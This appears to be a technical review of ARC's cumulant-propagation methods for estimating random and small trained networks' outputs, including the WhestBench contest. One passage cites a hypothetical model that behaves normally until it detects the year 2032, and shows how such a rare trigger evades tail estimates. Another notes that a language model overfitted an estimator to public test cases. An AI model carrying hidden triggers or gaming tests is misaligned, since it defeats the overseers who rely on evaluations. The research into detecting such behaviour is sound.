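| 4 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 2.68 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 |

The matching sample has 2n inputs and so an error of 1/(2n). If the estimator's error is proportional to (L/n)², as in the conjectured bound, the ratio of the estimator's error to the sample's should be proportional to L²/n. Doubling the width should then halve the ratio, which is almost exactly what happens in the row for eight layers. Multiplying the width by four and the depth by two should leave the ratio unchanged, and it is 0.11 for 4 layers at width 64, 0.11 for 8 layers at width 256 and 0.12 for 16 layers at width 1,024.

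The prediction works less well in very deep networks. At width 256, going from 32 to 48 layers raised the ratio only from 1.04 to 1.07, whereas scaling with L² would have more than doubled it. The contestant found that the estimator's unnormalised error stayed almost constant at this width from 24 layers onwards. The deepest networks also give the noisiest results. A few networks have far larger errors than the rest, and with sampling, the largest error rose from about 10 times the median at 24 layers to about 22 times at 48. The table therefore uses medians, since an average over five networks, as in the original experiment, would be unreliable at such depths.

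Where the pattern holds, a network twice as deep has to be four times as wide for K = 2 to keep the same advantage. ARC lists the case where depth grows in proportion to width as an open problem. If the pattern held there, K = 2 would eventually do worse than sampling, because L²/n would keep rising.

### Why errors build up

The error grows with depth mainly because the estimator passes earlier errors along. Means and covariances describe even a deep layer well enough for a single step to be fairly accurate. Henry (2026), the contestant who made the table, had tested this earlier in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* by giving a K = 2 estimator the true means and covariances entering the last of 32 layers and having it handle only that layer. The squared error was 1.16 × 10⁻⁶. When the estimator worked through all 32 layers using its own estimates, the error was 6.0 × 10⁻⁵, 52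 times as large.

Henry next corrected one statistic at a time, at every layer. Replacing only the estimated means with the true ones reduced the final error to 1.64 × 10⁻⁶. Replacing only the covariances raised it to 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is worse than making no correction. Henry concludes that the errors in the covariances partly cancel those in the means, so correcting one kind leaves more of the other uncancelled.

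In *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, Pepper (2026) found something similar with an estimator that is partly learned from data. When given the true means and covariances at every layer, a version of the estimator had about a fifth of quasi-Monte Carlo's error at equal compute. Without them, it was less accurate than sampling. Higher cumulants can still help, since K = 4 was more accurate than K = 3 at 32 layers in Cipo's test. But both results suggest that a remedy requiring less compute might exist if someone could stop the means from drifting.

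At equal compute, K = 2 and sampling perform about equally well on networks of this size, as the table above shows. Henry reports a much larger gap, but with unequal compute. Over 40 networks with 32 layers, ARC's own K = 2 code had a mean error of 6.28 × 10⁻⁵, about 39 times that of Henry's sampling-based contest entry. The entry could use up to 272 billion FLOPs on each network, while K = 2 uses about 3.8 billion by the published formula.

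Wu and colleagues believe it is possible to develop a sample-free algorithm whose error does not increase with depth, but they have not yet produced one.

### Removing the two adjustments

ARC described a form of cumulant propagation in 2022, and the new version depends on two adjustments to it. In the first, the algorithm approximates covariances after the ReLU using only the first terms of a series, but calculates quantities that involve the same neuron more than once, such as its variance, more exactly. The second applies when K is odd and adds one number that summarises part of the next order. For K = 1, this number is the layer's total variance.

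Wu and colleagues removed both adjustments and repeated the test. The error no longer fell as width increased, and at width 256 the estimators performed worse than sampling. When K is even, only the first adjustment applies, so removing it is enough to cause the failure.

Suppose the total entering a ReLU is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance after the ReLU is 0.341, but the first term of the covariance series gives 0.25, which is 27 per cent too low. For two different neurons, the neglected terms shrink as the width n grows, because their covariance is typically of order 1/√n. A neuron's covariance with itself does not shrink, so its estimated variance is 27 per cent too low at any width. In the next layer, the standard deviation calculated from these variances is about 14 per cent too small, which changes the estimated mean after the next ReLU.

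For K = 1, the simplified version does not track variance and assumes it is 1 everywhere. ARC says it found the adjustments only after it made outperforming sampling its research goal. Comparing the older form of the algorithm with ground truth at several widths exposes the flaw, even though the algorithm looks reasonable as written.

### Other activation functions

ReLU is convenient because simple formulas give its averages over a normal input. To see whether the results depended on ReLU, Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with GELU and tanh at width 256, again with 2 to 12 hidden layers. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Wu and colleagues describe the results for both as qualitatively similar to those for ReLU.

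For the tanh test, Wu and colleagues added a random constant, known as a bias, to each neuron's total after the first layer. Without biases, flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The average output would then be exactly zero, and an estimator that always returned zero would get a perfect score. The algorithm handles a bias simply by adding it to the estimated mean.

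Neither function has formulas as simple as ReLU's for the averages the algorithm needs, so the researchers evaluated each function at 100 fixed points and took a weighted average. They concede that this step is arguably a form of sampling and leave the question for later work. The step uses one neuron's activation function at a time and never runs the network, so it matters little to the accuracy comparison. The researchers tested all three functions only in random networks, so the similar results don't show how the method handles trained weights.

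### Wall-clock time

The results look weaker when measured by time instead of FLOPs. ARC acknowledges that its estimators often do worse than sampling on time, though not for networks with two hidden layers, and says it made no serious attempt to optimise the estimators. Sampling consists almost entirely of large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors and their software already handle very efficiently.

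Wu and colleagues mainly blame a small amount of inefficient Python code, an explanation that fits K = 2 better than K = 4. According to the paper's main text, matrix multiplications and similar operations account for almost all the FLOPs, but according to its appendix on counting, a large portion goes on entry-by-entry arithmetic at the activation functions. Based on the published formulas, the balance appears to depend on K. At width 256, lower-order terms make up about 1 per cent of the total for K = 2 but about 40 per cent for the basic version with K = 4. Rewriting a few slow routines could therefore fix most of the problem for K = 2, but K = 4 would need a way of passing cumulants through the activation function with less computation. Wu and colleagues call the problem a practical weakness of their series method and think that future work can correct it.

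## Rare outputs of random networks

Wu and colleagues also tested cumulant propagation on outputs too rare to appear in a small sample. The method's advantage over sampling was larger for these outputs than for averages, but it was of little use for the very rarest. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, Hilton (2025) explains that such small probabilities matter because a catastrophic output that almost never occurs in testing can become much more likely when the inputs change.

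### One threshold, many probabilities

The networks have width 256 and four hidden layers. The first three layers use ReLU, and the fourth uses a step function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3. Wu and colleagues used 205 sets of random weights and sorted the results by true probability into seven buckets, each centred on a power of ten. The bucket for 10⁻⁶, for example, runs from about 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁶.

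A single threshold produces such a wide range because the neurons have different averages. In a very wide network of this kind, the number entering a last-layer neuron varies with a standard deviation of about 0.89 as the network's input changes. Its average depends on the weights and differs from neuron to neuron, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the number is roughly Gaussian, it exceeds 3 on about one in 2,700 inputs when its average is 0, about two in a million when its average is −1.1, and about nine in a billion when its average is −2.

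These networks therefore have many rare outputs. By the same calculation, about 44 per cent of last-layer neurons fire less than once in 5,695 inputs, the number the sampling baseline uses.

### Why answering zero beats sampling

The estimator in this test is the factorised version of cumulant propagation with K = 3. The plain sampling baseline uses N = 5,695 runs of the network (1/N is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴), which take a similar number of FLOPs to the estimator. Another baseline always estimates zero.

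Suppose that the true probability p is far below 1/N. The sample then contains a hit with a probability of about Np, and one hit gives an estimate of 1/N. Such samples contribute about

Np × (1/N)² = p/N

to the mean squared error. Always answering zero has a squared error of p². Sampling is worse when p/N is greater than p², which means when p is less than 1/N.

The mean squared error of sampling is exactly p(1 − p)/N, so the two methods have equal error at p = 1/(N + 1), or 1 in 5,696. The table shows how quickly sampling gets worse below that point.

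| True probability | Chance that 5,695 inputs include a hit | Relative error of sampling | Relative error of answering zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 99.7% | 42% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 43% | 133% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 5.5% | 419% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.57% | 1,325% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.057% | 4,190% | 100% |

### Extending a sample into the tail

Even a sample with no hits shows how close the neuron's input usually comes to the threshold. Two further baselines use this information. Like plain sampling, they run the network on random inputs, but they record the number entering the step function instead of only whether it exceeded 3.

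Sampling with Gaussian extrapolation estimates the mean and variance of that number and calculates how often a Gaussian with the same mean and variance would exceed 3. It resembles a method that Wu and Hilton applied to language models.

Sampling with cumulant extrapolation also estimates the third cumulant, which measures skew. A positive value usually means that the distribution has a longer tail above its mean than below it. To turn these statistics into a probability, the method uses the same series expansion that cumulant propagation uses at an activation function. Let μ, σ and κ₃ be the mean, standard deviation and third cumulant of the number entering the step, let u = (3 − μ)/σ be the distance to the threshold in standard deviations, and let γ = κ₃/σ³ be the skewness. The estimate is then

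Q(u) + (γ/6)(u² − 1)φ(u),

where φ(u) is the height of the standard bell curve at u and Q(u) is the area under it beyond u. The first term is the Gaussian estimate and the second corrects it for skew.

Even a slight skew matters in the tail. For a threshold four standard deviations above the mean, the Gaussian estimate of the probability of exceeding it is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. A skewness of 0.1, which is hard to see on a graph of the distribution, roughly doubles that estimate by adding 3.3 × 10⁻⁵.

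Cumulant propagation applies the same correction but calculates μ, σ and κ₃ from the weights. With K = 3, it also tracks one number summarising part of the fourth-order cumulants, which adds another term to the estimate.

### How error grew with rarity

Cumulant propagation estimated probabilities of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of less than 30 per cent. Plain sampling with N = 5,695 inputs has a relative error of about 1,000 per cent at these probabilities, which are 100 times smaller than 1/N. It would need about 6.3 million inputs, or 1,100 times as many, to reduce its error to 30 per cent. For average outputs at the same width and depth, the best versions of cumulant propagation had only about 10 to 100 times less error than sampling at equal compute.

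Cumulant propagation outperformed all four baselines until the probability fell to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times below 1/N. Below that, no method did much better than answering zero. Over a hundredfold fall in probability, the estimator went from giving useful answers to having a relative error of around 100 per cent.

Sampling noise in the ground truth is unlikely to explain this decline. If the true values came from 2³⁴ inputs, as in the paper's main experiments, the noise at 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ would be only about 6 per cent.

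For the rarest outputs in the range, even a 10,000-fold advantage over sampling means little, because an estimate of zero scores as well as one from about 57 million sampled inputs.

ARC describes the main result more cautiously in its post on the paper, saying that the relative error is "sometimes" under 30 per cent for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N. The published figure is for a whole bucket of outputs, and the error for an individual output may be much larger.

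### What the baselines reveal

For probabilities below 1/N, cumulant propagation performed best, followed by sampling with cumulant extrapolation, sampling with Gaussian extrapolation, an estimate of zero, and plain sampling. Wu and colleagues also tried a variant that took the mean and variance from cumulant propagation and the tail from a Gaussian. With this variant, they tested statistics from both propagation and sampling, each with and without skew.

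| Source of the statistics | Gaussian tail | Tail corrected for skew |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled inputs | Better than zero | Better than the Gaussian tail |
| Network weights | Similar to the sampled version | Best |

When the tail is modelled as Gaussian, it makes little difference whether the mean and variance come from sampling or from the weights. Most of the error must therefore come from the shape of the tail rather than from noise in the mean and variance. Including the third cumulant improves the estimate even when that cumulant is computed from the same small sample, so part of cumulant propagation's advantage comes from modelling skew.

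The rest of the advantage appears when the third cumulant comes from the weights instead of the sample. By a rough calculation, sampling noise in the third cumulant affects the estimate more than noise in the mean and variance does. For a nearly Gaussian quantity, the standard error of a sampled skewness is about √(6/N), or 0.032 for 5,695 inputs. At a probability 100 times below 1/N, an error of that size shifts the estimate by about 54 per cent of the Gaussian value, compared with about 22 per cent for noise in the mean and variance.

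Wu and colleagues conclude that cumulant propagation computes third cumulants more accurately than sampling does. The comparison supports this, but cumulant propagation also includes a fourth-order summary that the sampled baseline lacks, and some of the gap between the two methods could come from that. Giving the baseline cumulant propagation's third cumulants, without the fourth-order summary, would separate the two effects.

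### Why the correction stops working

The skew correction is accurate when it is small compared with the Gaussian estimate, but its relative size grows roughly in proportion to u³. The table shows this effect for a case with a known answer, a gamma distribution with a skewness of 0.1, which looks like a slightly lopsided bell curve. Both estimates use the distribution's exact mean and variance, and the one in the last column also uses its exact third cumulant.

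| Threshold above the mean | True probability | Gaussian estimate | Estimate corrected for skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 32% too low | 3% too low |
| 4 standard deviations | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 60% too low | 18% too low |
| 5 standard deviations | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 83% too low | 46% too low |
| 6 standard deviations | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 95% too low | 76% too low |

The skewness here is assumed rather than measured from the networks, so the exact percentages don't carry over. But the pattern resembles the one in the experiment. The correction helps at every threshold, yet as the event becomes rarer, the errors of both estimates approach 100 per cent, the same error as answering zero, even when the third cumulant is known exactly.

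A negative skew can cause a worse failure, in which the formula gives a negative probability. With a skewness of −0.1 and a threshold four standard deviations above the mean, it gives −1.8 × 10⁻⁶. The true value for the mirror image of the same gamma distribution is 9.1 × 10⁻⁶, so an estimate of zero would be more accurate.

Adding corrections by tracking more cumulants may not solve the problem. For non-polynomial activation functions, such as ReLU and the step function, Wu and colleagues do not expect the full series of corrections to converge at any fixed width. They expect a series cut off at a fixed order to become accurate as the network gets wider and its distributions get closer to Gaussian. Wider networks should therefore allow good estimates further into the tail, but the published test uses only width 256.

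### Limits of the test

The experiment also uses only one depth, one threshold and one value of K. Cumulant propagation gets worse at estimating average outputs as networks get deeper, and the experiment does not show whether the method's advantage on rare outputs would hold at eight layers.

Sorting the outputs by true probability makes the results harder to use, because anyone who needs an estimate does not know the true probability. Suppose the estimator gives 10⁻⁶ for an output whose true probability is 10⁻⁴. This counts as a 99 per cent error in the 10⁻⁴ bucket and does not affect the score for the 10⁻⁶ bucket. A low error in the 10⁻⁶ bucket therefore doesn't show that an estimate of 10⁻⁶ is reliable. Sorting the outputs by estimated probability would show how often outputs estimated to be rare were in fact much more likely.

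The most important limit is that outputs may be rare for a different reason in trained networks. In these random networks, an output is rare because a nearly Gaussian quantity has to move unusually far from its average, so the body of the distribution is a good guide to the tail. A trained network may instead contain a separate mechanism that produces the rare output. Hilton imagines a model that checks whether the year is 2032 and behaves normally until the check returns yes, so its ordinary behaviour need not come close to the threshold first.

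The same formula can fail badly in such a case. Suppose the number entering the step is usually Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, but a trigger adds 10 to it on one input in a million. The true probability of exceeding 3 is about 10⁻⁶. The trigger barely changes the mean and variance and produces a skewness of only 0.008. Even with the exact mean, variance and third cumulant, the formula gives about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹, nearly 800 times too low. Adding the term for the exact fourth cumulant still leaves the estimate more than 100 times too low.

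## An open contest on deeper random networks

In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited outsiders to improve on cumulant propagation. Their ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, or WhestBench, accepts any method, including sampling. Refined forms of sampling did best on networks with 32 hidden layers. The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower, and cumulant propagation became competitive again.

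### The task and the prizes

An entry is a Python program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of every neuron over standard normal inputs. Only the estimates for the last layer count towards the score. The weights have the same distribution as in Wu and colleagues' experiments, but the contest leaves out the final weighted sum. According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the omission makes essentially no difference. ARC allowed sampling because it ultimately wants the best-performing algorithm, though it strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

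AIcrowd publishes practice networks with ground truth averaged over a billion inputs. The Phase 1 set has 1,000 networks, with a smaller set of 100 for quick tests. An entry's compute budget is about 15,000 times smaller than the compute used to calculate each network's ground truth. Entrants may use language models to write their programs. They may also include trained weights and lookup tables prepared in advance, and the compute used to prepare them doesn't count toward the budget.

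Phase 1 offers $50,000 in prizes and Phase 2 offers $100,000. In each phase, four fifths of the money goes to the three best scores and the rest to the entry that most advances ARC's research. AIcrowd decides the score prizes by rerunning each team's chosen entry on fresh networks from an unused random seed, rather than by using the public leaderboard. This penalises entries tuned to the public networks.

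### Width and depth in each phase

The warm-up opened on 28 May and Phase 1 on 18 June. Phase 2 submissions close on 17 October 2026, about a month later than first planned.

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width n | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Hidden layers L | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| L/n | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Budget per network (FLOPs) | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2⁴¹, about 2.2 × 10¹² |
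| (L/n)³ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |

In every phase, the budget allows about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network, so sampling can reach a variance-normalised error of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. If the constant in Wu and colleagues' conjectured bound were 1, the bound for K = 3 would be (L/n)³, which is about 130 times the sampling error in Phase 1 and a quarter of it in Phase 2. The constant is unknown, so this comparison only indicates which phase should favour propagation. Henry's equal-compute measurements for K = 2 are consistent with this, since propagation had 1.04 times the error of sampling at the Phase 1 shape and 0.12 times at the Phase 2 shape.

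The best warm-up entries appear to have been variants of K = 3 propagation, combined with learned networks that took its cumulants as input. AIcrowd found that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling. It then chose the Phase 2 network shape to make cumulant propagation more competitive, while keeping enough layers that depth remained a challenge.

### How the score treats compute

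The score for one network is

final-layer mean squared error × max(0.1, C/B),

where C is the compute used and B is the budget. Lower scores are better. If an entry exceeds the budget, the grader replaces its estimates with zeros and gives no discount for compute.

The organisers' pages give different values for the floor. AIcrowd's *Problem Setup*, written for the warm-up, gives 0.1, but in June the contest's main page gave 0.5, along with half the warm-up budget. Phase 1 scores fit the lower floor. One entry with an error of 1.218 × 10⁻⁶ used 10.95 per cent of the budget and scored 1.334 × 10⁻⁷, the product of the two. A Phase 2 entry that used about 25 per cent also received the full discount, and AIcrowd's list of changes for that phase does not mention the floor. The definition of C did change between the phases. Phase 2 counts only metered FLOPs, whereas Phase 1 also counted time spent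 outside the metered operations.

Under this rule, a plain sampler gains nothing from using more of its budget. Suppose one run takes c FLOPs and a single output has variance V. With N runs, the expected error is V/N and the share of the budget is Nc/B, so the expected score is

(V/N) × (Nc/B) = Vc/B.

N cancels out, so samples of 65,000 and 6,500 inputs have the same expected score. Below 6,500 the floor applies, so the error keeps growing as N shrinks but the discount stays the same.

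At 32 layers, V is about 0.04, which gives an expected score of 6.2 × 10⁻⁷. The grader's reference sampler averaged 6.47 × 10⁻⁷. A sampler can improve on this only by reducing the variance or the compute per run. A propagation method that uses a tenth of the budget or less only needs an error below about 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ to beat the reference sampler.

### Sampling in evenly spaced directions

About twenty contestants published accounts of their Phase 1 methods. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a digest produced partly by a language model, covers most of them. (jamesrahenry is the same Henry who measured K = 2 at different widths and depths.) The accounts are a small and selective sample, since the score prizes give contestants a reason to keep their methods secret. The digest's first version, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites a contestant who scanned 1,405 graded entries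 and found 864 with better scores than their own, nearly all undocumented.

Many of the documented entries exploit the fact that the contest networks have no biases. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z), so doubling the input doubles every activation in the network. The length and direction of a standard normal input are also independent. As skibidi toilet and others noted, the average therefore splits exactly into two factors:

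average output = average input length × average output over inputs of length 1.

The first factor has a formula and is about 15.98 for 256 inputs. Replacing the random lengths with this number reduces the error by only about 1 per cent in samplers that already rescale their inputs. The main benefit of the replacement is that entrants then only have to choose the directions, which they can space evenly.

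Several teams independently chose the same set of directions, known as a Kerdock design. It consists of 129 groups, each with 256 directions at right angles to one another. Directions from different groups are nearly perpendicular, at 86 or 94 degrees. Adding the opposite of every direction gives 66,048 inputs. An entrant rotates the whole set at random, runs the network on each input, averages the outputs and multiplies by 15.98.

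Running the network normally on all 66,048 inputs would exceed the Phase 1 budget by about 2 per cent. Entrants save compute with a fast transform for the first layer and a variant of Strassen's algorithm for the others. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry with an error of 2.416 × 10⁻⁷ and a score of 1.55 × 10⁻⁷. The score is 4.2 times better than plain sampling's, partly because the error is lower and partly because it used only about 64 per cent of the budget.

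Better fixed directions could reduce the error only slightly. The contestant kaileh57 proved that, averaged over very wide random networks of this depth, no fixed set of the same size can have an expected error more than 0.0233 per cent lower. The proof allows any non-negative weights on the directions, but does not cover directions or weights that depend on the network.

The measured gains from these designs are less certain than they look. In Cipo's tests, adding the 129th group of directions reduced the error by 19 per cent, but another contestant, ely2sh, measured a reduction of only about 1 per cent. The two results have not been reconciled. In ely2sh's tests, the error on a single network varied by a factor of about three to five across ten rotations of the same directions, so a comparison that uses only one rotation can easily be misleading.

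A second group of methods saves compute on neurons that rarely change state. Team SOX first roughly estimated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each neuron's input. If μ/σ is below −3, the neuron is almost always off and its output is nearly zero. If μ/σ is above 3, the neuron is almost always on, so the ReLU leaves its input unchanged and the calculation is linear. The team used its samples on the neurons in between and scored 1.551 × 10⁻⁷, almost the same as skye_nygaard.

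Removing too many rarely active neurons increases the error. After 1,024 trial runs, ely2sh could remove neurons that had been active up to about eight times with little effect on the error. Raising the limit to 16 made the network only 7 per cent narrower but doubled the error. jamesrahenry concludes that rarely active neurons can affect later layers far more than expected from their activity.

The Kerdock method chooses its inputs deterministically, but it still runs the network on them and averages the results. The same input directions would work for any network of this kind, and the method doesn't require an explanation of what the weights do. In that respect, it is much closer to sampling than to the deductive estimators ARC hoped to see.

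### Correcting the errors of propagation

On networks of the Phase 1 shape, ARC's K = 2 code had nearly 100 times the error of a full-budget sample. Propagation uses far less compute, but the scoring gives no additional credit for using less than a tenth of the budget, so contestants tried to reduce propagation's error by fitting corrections to random networks.

The simplest correction multiplies the K = 2 estimates at the last layer by a constant. The contestant pscamillo found that these estimates are consistently too high, and that a constant of 0.9921 reduces their squared error by a factor of about three. At 32 layers, this made K = 2 about as accurate as K = 3, which takes roughly 500 times as much compute. Another contestant later independently fitted a constant of 0.9928. Nobody has derived the constant from the propagation equations, so there is no formula for its value at other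 widths and depths.

Henry instead fitted a correction at every layer and reached an error of 5.89 × 10⁻⁶. Errors in the means and covariances partly cancel, so the corrections have to be fitted on statistics that earlier corrections have already changed.

Pepper trained the whole propagation method on about 500,000 random networks. The resulting estimator had an error of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. A later check showed that its most elaborate component took 61 per cent of the compute but had almost no effect on the estimates.

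Cipo improved the propagation step itself. The new version starts from K = 3 and rebuilds the fourth-order part at each layer from at most four patterns of variation, instead of tracking every fourth-order cumulant. On 30 networks, it had 77 per cent less error than K = 3 and 48 per cent less than K = 4, using about 1/200 of K = 4's compute. Its error was still about eight times that of Kerdock directions on the same networks.

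The contestant trim_qewas tested whether a better correction could have closed the gap by replacing parts of an estimator with their true values. With the true mean and covariance at every layer, a K = 2 method would score 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, which would beat the documented entries but not the leader on the final public board. This score is a limit for methods that improve only those two statistics, but methods that carry more information forward, as Cipo's does, could do better.

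### Combining propagation with sampling

Hybrids use propagation to correct a sample. One way is a control variate, a quantity that varies with the output and whose true average is approximately known. The entrant runs the network on a sample and records the average activations at an intermediate layer as well as at the end. Propagation supplies a separate estimate of the intermediate averages. If the sampled averages are higher, the sample was probably unrepresentative in a way that also affected the output. The corrected estimate is

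Y − β(Z − m),

where Y is the sampled average output, Z is the sampled average at the intermediate layer, m is propagation's estimate of that average, and β converts a difference at that layer into a difference at the output.

If m were exact and β well chosen, the variance would be multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two sampled averages. A later layer correlates more strongly with the output, but propagation is less accurate there, and any error in m passes into the final estimate. The contestant mliston found that with a nearly exact m, a correction at layer 24 removed 45 per cent of the error and later layers worked better, but later layers worked worse when m came from ordinary propagation.

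Cipo made the correction at layer 9, where propagation is still fairly accurate, and applied only three quarters of it. This reduced the error of a Kerdock estimate by 17.6 per cent (95 per cent interval 7.8 to 26.3) and improved the result on 34 of 50 networks. The entry scored 9.09 × 10⁻⁸, among the best documented results. Propagation's error grows with depth, which limits hybrids too, but propagation can still improve a good sampler.

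A simpler hybrid takes a weighted average of two estimates. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a Phase 2 write-up, gives a weight of 0.75 to covariance propagation and 0.25 to a sample made of opposite pairs. If the two errors are unrelated and the sample's squared error is three times that of propagation, these weights are the best possible and give 25 per cent less squared error than propagation alone. The write-up reports a 24.85 per cent reduction from its baseline.

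### Scores at the end of Phase 1

The table compares documented Phase 1 entries with plain sampling and with the leader on the final public board. Both columns are in units of 10⁻⁷.

| Method | Final-layer error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leading entry (ednacob), method unpublished | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Kerdock directions with a correction at layer 9 (Cipo) | 1.9 | 0.91 |
| Kerdock directions, rarely active neurons dropped (kaileh57) | 2.1 | 0.97 |
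| Kerdock directions (skye_nygaard) | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Plain sampling | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| K = 2 with fitted corrections (Henry) | 59 | 18 |
| Learned propagation (Pepper) | 150 | 20 |

Two entries with much better scores, 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, disappeared from the public board when it was last re-scored. Their errors were about 10⁻⁹, far lower than any published technique achieved. Plain sampling would need about 40 million runs to match them, around 600 times the budget.

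The new leader's low error is also unexplained. It is about a fifth of the Kerdock entries' error, which is lower than kaileh57's theorem allows for a fixed set of directions of that size. The leading entry may weight the directions differently for each network. The contestant andrei_bulzan found that weights chosen with knowledge of the true answer could reduce the error by a factor of about five, even on outputs not used to choose them, but weights chosen from information available to an estimator reduced it by only about 1 per cent. The similar factor of five is weak evidence that the leading entry works this way.

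AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on private networks when it opened Phase 2, so the public ranking was provisional. The 50 networks behind the public scores may also have been unusually easy. Pepper drew 20,000 random groups of networks from the larger practice set, and only 0.19 per cent had an average error as low as the public group's.

### Disputes over counted compute

ARC warned at the start that its FLOP counter was "definitely hackable". Changes to how FLOPs were counted also affected the results, even without any hacking. The first Phase 1 counter gave 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic the same weight, and AIcrowd later doubled the weight of 64-bit arithmetic. The score of Henry's entry rose from 9.97 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.77 × 10⁻⁶, although its estimates were unchanged. Many contestants resubmitted in 32 bits after such changes. One of them, konstantin_baltsat, fell from 16th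 to 40th place, although the entry's error did not change.

A bug in the operation counter gave a similar advantage. For sums above a certain size, it counted the multiplications but not the additions, so an entry could use roughly twice as many samples within the limit. The contestant mliston disclosed the bug and declared their own best score, 8.62 × 10⁻⁸, invalid. Another contestant had done an audit and found no such loophole, but had checked only smaller sums.

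The charge for unmetered time caused a different distortion. In andrei_bulzan's entry, operations outside the counter took 0.171 seconds, or 0.4 per cent of the running time, but made up 12 per cent of the compute charged. Ordinary variation in machine speed could therefore hide a real improvement of less than 1 per cent.

These problems changed scores by up to a factor of about two, enough to change the ranking of entries that use similar methods. They are too small to explain why Henry's corrected propagation scored nearly 20 times worse than Cipo's hybrid. The Phase 1 result in favour of sampling is therefore more reliable than the exact ranking.

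Phase 2 has stricter rules. All numerical work must go through the counter, and AIcrowd prohibits compiled code, outside numerical libraries and parallel threads. An entry may use up to 0.4 seconds per network for bookkeeping, but not for calculation. The daily limit also fell from 50 submissions per team to 10, which makes it harder to tune an entry to the public networks. Contestants can do this unintentionally. One entrant found, after a second model checked the work, that a language model had fitted the estimator to the public test cases.

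### Propagation in Phase 2

During Phase 2, a one-person team ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard with factorised K = 3 propagation. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes the entry, which had an error of 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ and used 25 per cent of the budget, for a score of 5.40 × 10⁻⁹.

Plain sampling would probably score more than 100 times worse. At 16 layers, the variance of an output should fall between its values at eight layers (0.18) and 32 layers (0.04). With a budget of 65,536 runs, the expected score of plain sampling would therefore be between about 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁶. Refined sampling would do better, but in Phase 1 the documented versions improved on plain sampling by a factor of about seven at most.

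The Phase 2 networks have half as many layers as those in Phase 1 and are four times as wide, so the change in results is what the conjectured bound suggests. It doesn't show that anyone has solved the problem of depth. The entry shows only that propagation can compete near the top, and 504aldo did not expect to catch the leaders, who may be using different methods. The prize ranking will depend on the private re-run. A contestant's AIcrowd forum post says the winners will be announced on 15 November.

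## Tiny networks trained on algorithmic tasks

An estimator for random networks can treat most details of the weights as noise. Training makes the weights depend on one another in ways that affect accuracy, so an estimator for a trained network must account for this dependence. Researchers have tried this on networks with ten to about 8,500 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the largest number in a list. Some estimates came very close to the truth, but nobody appears to have matched sampling on one network with 432 parameters.

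### Networks small enough to test on every input

A computer can test a network on every possible input if the network takes only short lists of whole numbers. Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) describe a network trained to output the largest of four numbers. A program runs it on every possible list and counts the correct answers, which gives an accuracy of 0.9973. Checking every list amounts to a proof of the network's accuracy, but most of that proof is the record of the program running, which gets longer with every extra list.

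Trying every possible list becomes impractical as the lists get longer. Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, studied a network that outputs the largest of k different whole numbers between 1 and n. There are n!/(n − k)! possible lists. With n = 64, that is about 15 million lists of four numbers but 5.5 × 10¹⁷ lists of ten, the length Wu used. Trying every list of ten would take about 17 years at a billion lists a second, so Wu estimated the true value from a sample of 10,000 lists.

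### Finding the largest of ten numbers

Wu's network is a small transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. It represents each number in the list and its position by 32 coordinates. An attention step compares the last number with every number in the list and gives each position a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. Each position then contributes to 64 scores, called logits, in proportion to its weight. A final softmax step turns the logits into a probability for each of the 64 possible answers. Wu estimated soft accuracy, the average probability that the network gives to the correct answer.

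The estimator makes 64 estimates, one for each possible correct answer, and weights them by how often each answer occurs. For example, the largest number is 64 in about 16 per cent of the lists. The estimator represents each uncertain quantity by the averages of ten equally likely bins. To add or multiply two quantities, it treats them as independent, combines all 100 pairs of bin averages, sorts the results and groups them into ten new bins.

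The calculation is exact, apart from the binning, until the attention scores become weights. Each weight is one exponential divided by a sum of ten, and the estimator assumes that all ten exponentials vary independently, which is slightly wrong because no number can appear twice in the list. It also makes the more doubtful assumption that a position's weight is independent of what the position adds to the logits, even though both depend on the number there. Finally, it treats the contributions of different positions as independent, although the weights must sum to 1.

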